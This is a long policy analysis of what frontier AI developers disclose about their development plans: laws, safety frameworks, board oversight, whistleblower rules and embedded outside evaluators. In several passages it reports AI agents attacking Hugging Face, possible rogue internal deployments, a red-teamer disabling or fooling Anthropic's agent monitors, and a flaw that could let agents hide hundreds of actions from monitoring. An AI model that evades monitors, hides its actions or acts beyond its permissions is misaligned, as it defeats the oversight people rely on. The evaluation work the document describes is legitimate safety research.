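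The free-speech claim could matter more for roadmaps than the trade-secret claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few disclosure rules would survive. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

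But requirements to disclose forecasts may be unconstitutional even if xAI loses. On November 9 the same court ruled on two California climate laws, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports. Companies must still report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, because those are facts about their business. The judges found that requiring companies to publish reports on climate-related financial risks, however, probably violates the First Amendment, because it compels them to make predictive and subjective judgments about strategy and future operations.

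Much of a development roadmap consists of predictions about strategy and future operations. A law that made companies publish one would face the same objection, especially over forecasts of what a model will be able to do, which are the most useful part. The climate decision was split two to one and may not survive further review, and a court might also think that preventing mass deaths justifies more compelled disclosure than informing investors does. Still, a legislator drafting such a law would be wise to have companies send forecasts to a regulator in confidence. Courts may accept that more readily than compulsory publication, although this is far from certain.

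### Three lines from a roadmap

Suppose the invented developer's plans in early 2027 include these lines:

- "We have reserved 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for 2028."
- "AI systems should be doing most of our research by June 2028."
- "The monitor that is meant to stop the new model from evading oversight will not be ready when staff start using the model in August."

The company may keep the reserved capacity from the public. No state law requires it to publish the number, so it doesn't need the redaction clause to withhold it. If the number appeared in its safety framework, the company could probably redact it as a trade secret, unless it had already disclosed the number to investors in a public filing. The supplier's prices would be harder to classify, because they may be the supplier's secret as well.

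The company may also withhold its total capacity for the following year from California and New York, since neither state requires companies to disclose it. The notice to the European Commission doesn't have to include the figure either, because that notice covers only one model.

The June 2028 target is harder to defend as a trade secret, because a date without a method doesn't help anyone copy anything. The developer can still withhold it from the public, because no law requires its publication. Under Hattingh's exception, whether the developer could withhold the date would depend on whether people could understand the risks without it. They probably wouldn't need the exact month, but they would need to know that the company expected to hand over most of its research soon.

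European officials might get part of this line through the code of practice, either in the six-month outlook or, if the developer has defined a risk tier that covers automated research, in its forecasts. The developer couldn't refuse by citing secrecy, because confidentiality rules bind the officials. But it could truthfully leave the June target out of a six-month outlook written in November 2027, since June would be seven months away.

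Overseers most need to see the line about the unfinished monitor. It is a doubtful trade secret, because a competitor would gain little from knowing that the monitor is late. Disclosing the delay might considerably damage the company's reputation, but avoiding embarrassment isn't the kind of commercial value that the trade secret test protects. Publishing the exact weakness could help someone exploit it, so the developer would have a good case for redacting the technical details on grounds of cybersecurity or public safety.

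That doesn't permit the developer to imply that the monitor works. According to Davis Polk, New York's act restricts false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would have trouble claiming good faith if its published framework described the monitor as a working safeguard while its roadmap listed the monitor as not ready.

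The developer would also have a weak case for keeping the problem from the states. If its assessment of the risks from internal use found that the monitor wasn't ready, an honest summary of that assessment would have to include that finding. But the states would receive the summary only after staff had started using the model without the monitor.

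## What do the companies' own safety frameworks promise to reveal?

Anthropic promises to disclose more than the law requires. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it publishes dated goals for its safeguards and an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides that a model used only by its staff is much riskier than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It doesn't promise to tell the public or any government about a training run it is planning. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by publishing target dates for two of its research goals.

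### From limits to disclosure

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) mainly set limits on the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Outsiders had less need for a training schedule under that promise, because the company was supposed to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

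Version 3.0 dropped the promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic reasons that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to following the industry list on its own. Anthropic (2026) also promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions when it announced the rewrite.

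In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make the company harder to trust. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

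If Anthropic's old limits wouldn't have held under pressure, it was better for the company to say so than to leave them in place. But outsiders now have to judge for themselves whether Anthropic is moving too fast, which is hard without seeing its development schedule.

Anthropic still makes a few conditional promises. If it has built or is about to build what it calls a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have stronger protections than it does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. One likely reason is that competitors keep their roadmaps secret.

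### Dated goals for safeguards

Anthropic shares its full Frontier Safety Roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a redacted version. Anthropic (2026) says the redactions protect intellectual property and keep details of current defences from attackers. The roadmap's goals cover security, misuse, policy and alignment, which means making sure models don't cause harm on their own. The company promises to report publicly on whether it meets these goals, though they are not hard commitments.

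Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it did.

| Goal | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; on May 5 Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| First phase of a study of extreme security practices | May 15, 2026 | Postponed on May 5 to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
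| Find weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, with part of the work short of the plan |

The third goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It compared the system with people competing for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself, and as of October it had not published the fuller account it planned.

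The last goal is harder to grade. It involves Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public document on how its models should behave. The company had planned to test its safety arguments thoroughly, probably by using deliberately misaligned models, but acknowledges doing less of this than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. The label "retired" understates the fact that the goal was partly missed, but readers can see this because the original text is still there.

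Small changes in wording can also matter. Anthropic first planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. In July, in an edit it described as a clarification, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, which could be months later.

The archive also weakens the argument that plans change too quickly to share, because Anthropic moves its dates, explains why and keeps the old versions.

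The safety roadmap does contain one forecast about capabilities. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, then told them on November 10 that it had reached it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall progress.

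Two of Anthropic's relevant safety goals are due on January 1, 2027. One is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. The other is to automate investigations of attacks that misuse its models. A broad upgrade of the company's security is due six months later. These safeguards might still be ready before the future models Anthropic has in mind, but outsiders can't tell because they don't have dates for the models.

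### Which internal models the public hears about

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It sets out the company's evidence about its models' abilities, the protections in place, the remaining danger, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. The report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, but only some of the models reserved for staff.

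Anthropic must include an internal model in its reports if it decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The only risks that count are sabotage by a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting and automated research. At a minimum, the company must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model that makes human researchers several times faster might not fall under that minimum requirement, even though it could help the company finish its next model months sooner.

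The forward-looking part of a Risk Report covers plans to monitor and reduce risk. Anthropic has to discuss its future models' capabilities only if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It must then describe what it knows about how its "current and future model capabilities" compare with its rivals'. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

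These rules have already led Anthropic to disclose an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, names Mythos 5 and "Model 2" in its contents. Its coverage date was July 15, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* described as "quite a while" ago. According to a METR investigation relayed in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, two more unreleased models finished training in August–September and September–October, too late for the August report. Given its coverage date, that report must have appeared by August 14, so the next one isn't due until mid-February 2027.

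To fill gaps like this, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

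The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of missing a disclosure of this kind. It argues that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to outside partners well before April 7, 2026, without the analysis its policy then required. Anthropic revised its rules on separate analyses in May. The current wording applies when the company "publicly" deploys a model, so Anthropic could argue that a trial with a few selected customers isn't public.

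The rules for internal models now matter more. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During the pause, fewer new models will enter Risk Reports automatically through public release, and whether a model is included will more often depend on how dangerous Anthropic judges it to be.

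It is also unclear whether a government could enforce the 30-day rule. The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal requirements such as California's in separate documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a regulator would need some other legal basis to enforce the 30-day rule.

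### Redactions and compulsory review

The policy lists four reasons for removing material from the public version of a Risk Report:

- legal duties, including contracts with other companies;
- intellectual property, including technical details, trade secrets and "other confidential business information";
- public safety, if someone could use the information to cause harm;
- personal privacy.

This lets Anthropic redact more than California lets developers redact from the documents they must publish. Confidential business information can include things that aren't trade secrets, and the policy also allows redactions for reasons it doesn't list. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that these will often be very general. One entry in the table of contents of an earlier Anthropic risk report reads only "[Appendix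 redacted]".

Companies can also combine these grounds. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions to METR's November investigation, which was not a Risk Report, by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

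Outside review is meant to make up for what the public can't read. Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and they comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions are reasonable. They can't publish confidential details such as a model's size or cost. Anthropic has tried this voluntarily, and the first result, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion.

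A review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they remove so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (who runs the policy), the board and the trust can each decide whether redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report.

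This makes some sense, because Anthropic can either publish enough for outsiders to check its case or keep more secret and let an independent expert check it. But a report on a less capable model can be heavily redacted with no compulsory review, so a lot depends on which models count as highly capable.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is reached if either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

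Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so a company would need roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. The faster rate is compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without much such help over at least three generations of models.

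Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company argues that such a trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but it also shows how much control the company has over when the compulsory review begins.

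In November, Anthropic said that it had met the acceleration threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the evidence in her colleagues' report as showing this, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Zinner reports that Anthropic doesn't consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. The acceleration test measures the company's progress, while the review rule requires a particular model to cross the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any highly capable model for an outsider to review. Anthropic could settle the matter by commissioning a full review of its next Risk Report anyway.

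### Dating the disclosures for one model

Suppose the invented developer had adopted Anthropic's policy word for word, and obeyed every rule but disclosed as late as it could. It published a Risk Report on May 31, 2027, finished training its new model on July 30 and gave the model to its staff on August 2.

| Date | Event | What outsiders learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Staff start using the model | Nothing |
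| August 16 | The company decides that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Nothing yet; the 30 days begin |
| August 31 | It publishes a Risk Report with a coverage date of August 1 | Possibly nothing, since staff didn't yet have the model on August 1 |
| September 15 | Deadline for the separate analysis | The model's main risks |
| February 29, 2028 | Deadline for the next Risk Report | A fuller account, with a look back at the decision to let staff use the model |
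| March 7 | Reviewers receive the report, if review is compulsory | Reviewers see nearly everything |
| April 6 | Date by which the company asks for their comments | The reviewers' published opinion |

The public would learn about the model 44 days after staff began using it, and about two weeks before California and New York received their confidential summaries. That is a real gain for a voluntary rule, but the announcement would still come eight months after the company decided to train the model, and the policy would not have required an earlier one.

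August 16 matters most because the company chooses that date. If it took until September 30 to decide how risky the model was, the analysis wouldn't be due until October 30, just before the planned launch. If it decided that the model wasn't significantly riskier, it wouldn't have to disclose anything to the public before the launch, and might never have to if it kept the model in-house.

Mandatory outside review comes even later, because the rule applies to Risk Reports and apparently not to the separate analyses. In this example, the reviewers' comments appear eight months after staff first used the model, by which time it may have helped build its successor.

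### What the other frameworks cover

Companies revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic updated its own four times between April and July 2026. None of its main rivals' 2025 frameworks promised to notify outsiders before a training run: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. OpenAI planned to rewrite its rules after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

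All four frameworks dealt in some way with models inside the company. OpenAI's April 2025 version covered significant AI agents that only its staff could use, if those agents greatly advanced the frontier. It also required safeguards during development for models that reached the highest risk level, "Critical". In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's framework restricted a high-risk model to a small group of experts and called for stopping development of one that reached its critical level. These rules limit what a company does, but an outsider would not necessarily learn that any of them had been triggered.

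xAI's framework came closer to a roadmap in one respect. The company said that it might publish the share of its code that its models write, and survey its employees about the advances they expected in AI. A regular survey of that kind would give outsiders a forecast from the people best placed to make one. But "might" leaves xAI free to publish neither.

OpenAI allowed itself to summarise or remove test results and details of safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. xAI allowed redactions to protect public safety, national security and intellectual property, and said it might give complete versions to qualified outside testers or government agencies. OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators if it thought a release warranted deeper testing and suitable ones were available. Meta consulted outside experts on how people might misuse a model, which is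 useful but is not a review of the company's conclusions. Anthropic's rule is firmer because it makes a review compulsory under certain conditions, although people at Anthropic and its trust decide whether those conditions apply.

### OpenAI's dated research goals

OpenAI has published a schedule for automating its own research, though none of these frameworks requires it to. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He acknowledged that OpenAI might fail completely, but thought the public should know about the goals because their possible effects were so large.

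This is part of a capability roadmap, and the company published it voluntarily, eleven months before the first deadline. It gave governments, rivals and the company's staff a date to plan around. It also shows that a developer can announce an uncertain research goal without presenting it as a guarantee.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

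OpenAI set the goal, defined it and decided it had met it. The need for human help doesn't disprove the claim, because interns need help too. But "intern" could describe systems with very different abilities, and Altman's original announcement didn't include a test an outsider could have run at the deadline. If OpenAI had given an evaluator a fixed set of research tasks and a pass mark in October 2025, the evaluator could have checked the result eleven months later without publishing the tasks.

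The second goal has the same problem, and more depends on it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. An overseer doesn't know which training runs OpenAI plans in the 18 months between the two dates, how much computing power it will give to automated research, or how much human direction a "true" researcher would still need. The target date also doesn't show when the company will start relying on early versions of the system, which could happen well before March 2028.

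## What do boards, employees and outside evaluators get to see?

Directors and employees generally see more of a developer's plans than anyone else. Some people inside OpenAI, for example, must know which training runs it plans to do before March 2028. But insiders can tell almost nobody outside the company. Outside evaluators can publish some of what they learn, though companies mostly show them models that already exist. Six evaluators now working inside Anthropic may see more.

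### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's directors hear about most risk decisions after management has made them. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. They promptly send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and staff feedback on it. The feedback may be the most useful part because it can show directors where the company's own experts disagreed. A report needs approval from the two bodies only when it relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

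The trust also gets something closer to a roadmap. Anthropic promises to brief it regularly on "plans and developments related to our Risk Reports, including model training". An honest briefing on model training would presumably include the next training run, but the policy doesn't define "regularly" or specify how far ahead the briefings must extend.

The policy makes no similar promise to the board, which probably doesn't need one. Directors can ask managers for their plans, and are unlikely to approve Anthropic's computing contracts without seeing what the capacity is for. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff complaints that the company has broken its policy, and prompt notice of any that prove true and involve a material safety risk.

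Neither the board nor the trust has an obvious way to warn outsiders. Directors normally owe their company confidentiality, and the policy's governance rules don't provide for either body to take a worrying plan to a regulator. The trust has some indirect power, because it can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. But a reviewer would comment on the report, which doesn't have to mention the next training run.

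### What OpenAI's directors know

Directors can use their powers only if managers keep them informed. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that the board was not told about ChatGPT's launch in advance and learned of it from Twitter. Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

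Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring to proceed, with conditions. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee oversees model development and deployment, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors may consider only OpenAI's mission,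 not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything extra they get about safety. This would not necessarily have helped in 2022, because directors can't tell Kolter about a launch or training run if managers haven't told them about it. The nonprofit can also ask for access to the corporation's research, models and staff. If the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore probably get a roadmap if it knew what to ask for.

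Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, looked at how the committee had used its powers. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company hadn't pushed back. The committee therefore has some influence over finished models. But its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help with oversight. It also couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures of OpenAI's test environments before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

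The memorandum also gave a government official a regular chance to ask about OpenAI's plans. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of another nonprofit committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. The memorandum doesn't mention training schedules, but nothing in it stops the office from asking about them.

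Attorney general Rob Bonta had a standing right to meet OpenAI's managers, but these meetings did not satisfy him. On November 16, 2026, he sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleged that nobody knows the full extent of its violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports on the attack and dealt constructively with his office.

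### What employees can see and say

Researchers have to know at least part of a development roadmap to carry it out. Anthropic also shares its finished, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. These readers can object if the public version omits too much. They can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, including to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member.

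Telling outsiders is much harder for employees. A confidentiality agreement typically forbids them to reveal non-public business information, including plans, even after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign such clauses by threatening to take away shares they had already earned. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns in public. A former Anthropic employee could therefore say that the company is moving too fast, but would take a legal risk by revealing the date of its next training run as evidence.

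Federal trade-secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. But a dangerous training plan may well be legal, in which case this protection wouldn't apply.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a developer to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify.

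Suppose a safety researcher at the invented developer learns in January that the monitor for the new model won't be ready when staff start using the model in August. She could tell the attorney general seven months before the danger arose, earlier than any report the state requires. The company might answer that its activities posed no danger yet, because it could still finish the monitor or delay the launch. She would have an even weaker claim to protection if she reported only that the company expected AI to do most of its research by June 2028. SB 53 would not protect her if she told a journalist or an outside evaluator, since neither is on its list of recipients.

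The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide who report legal violations, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, and companies couldn't make them sign these rights away. They could report to federal agencies or Congress, but the bill doesn't list private evaluators as recipients either.

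That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but employees who don't know what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

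### METR's pilot with four companies

The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

By late 2025, METR wanted to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of testing one model at a time around its release (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). This approach suits internal models better because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026.

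According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and trends in the pace of progress. METR could use these trends to estimate how capable the next models might be, but they don't show when a company will start its next training run.

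METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report, but none could veto the report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

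The companies could, however, leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. This may have persuaded some to join, but it also means that readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out when it saw its private report.

Companies could redact or anonymise any of their own non-public information. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It found no redactions it needed to flag beyond those noted in the text, but said that some interesting supporting details were removed without mention.

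METR acknowledges that needing the companies' cooperation affected what it reported. It left out some unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator would drop claims it couldn't defend anyway. But a regulator deciding which developer to inspect would want the comparisons that METR avoided.

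A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes in the same way. Anthropic could use this finding to fix its monitors before a stronger model arrived, which shows that an evaluator can help with future risks without seeing a development plan.

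### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of its models. For a review published in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and welcomed the company's greater openness about redactions.

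In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic gave METR a revised version on March 3, before updating the public one. METR expected the public version to have the same content, and promised to review the report again if any differences materially affected its opinion. Without that check, a company could get a reviewer's approval for one document and publish a weaker one.

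METR was less convinced by the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions, which people are bad at answering accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, which makes this objection look well founded.

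These reviews cover existing models, and not always the newest. METR published its criticism on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but the review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It therefore did not address whether Mythos was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies had already tried something similar. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that for three weeks that summer, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received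 a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

Anthropic's new arrangement is more open. By October 15, six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The main arrangements are these:

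| Evaluator and company | Subject | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
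| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Nothing about models that only staff can use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | General findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of seeing plans. The company's risk assessors need to know when the next model is due, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. If METR asked when the next training run will start, it might well get an answer.

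It is less clear whether METR could publish the answer. Anthropic describes the grounds for redaction as narrow, but the heavy redactions in METR's November investigation suggest that in practice those grounds could cover a training schedule. METR could still tell readers that it disagreed with a redaction, without revealing what was removed.

Each of OpenAI's outside evaluators has a set task, and none of those tasks is to examine the company's plans. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. In early 2027, Transluce and OpenAI hope to study how test results affect decisions to release a model, which might bring Transluce closer to the company's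 planning. Thezvi points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

This looks much narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If someone not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also says the industry has no standards for this work yet.

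Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This makes some sense, because a single employee can be wrong. But it could let OpenAI suppress an awkward remark about its plans, since a plan is often hard to confirm without asking the people who made it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

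Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Apollo will have six people for four months, which should allow more careful work.

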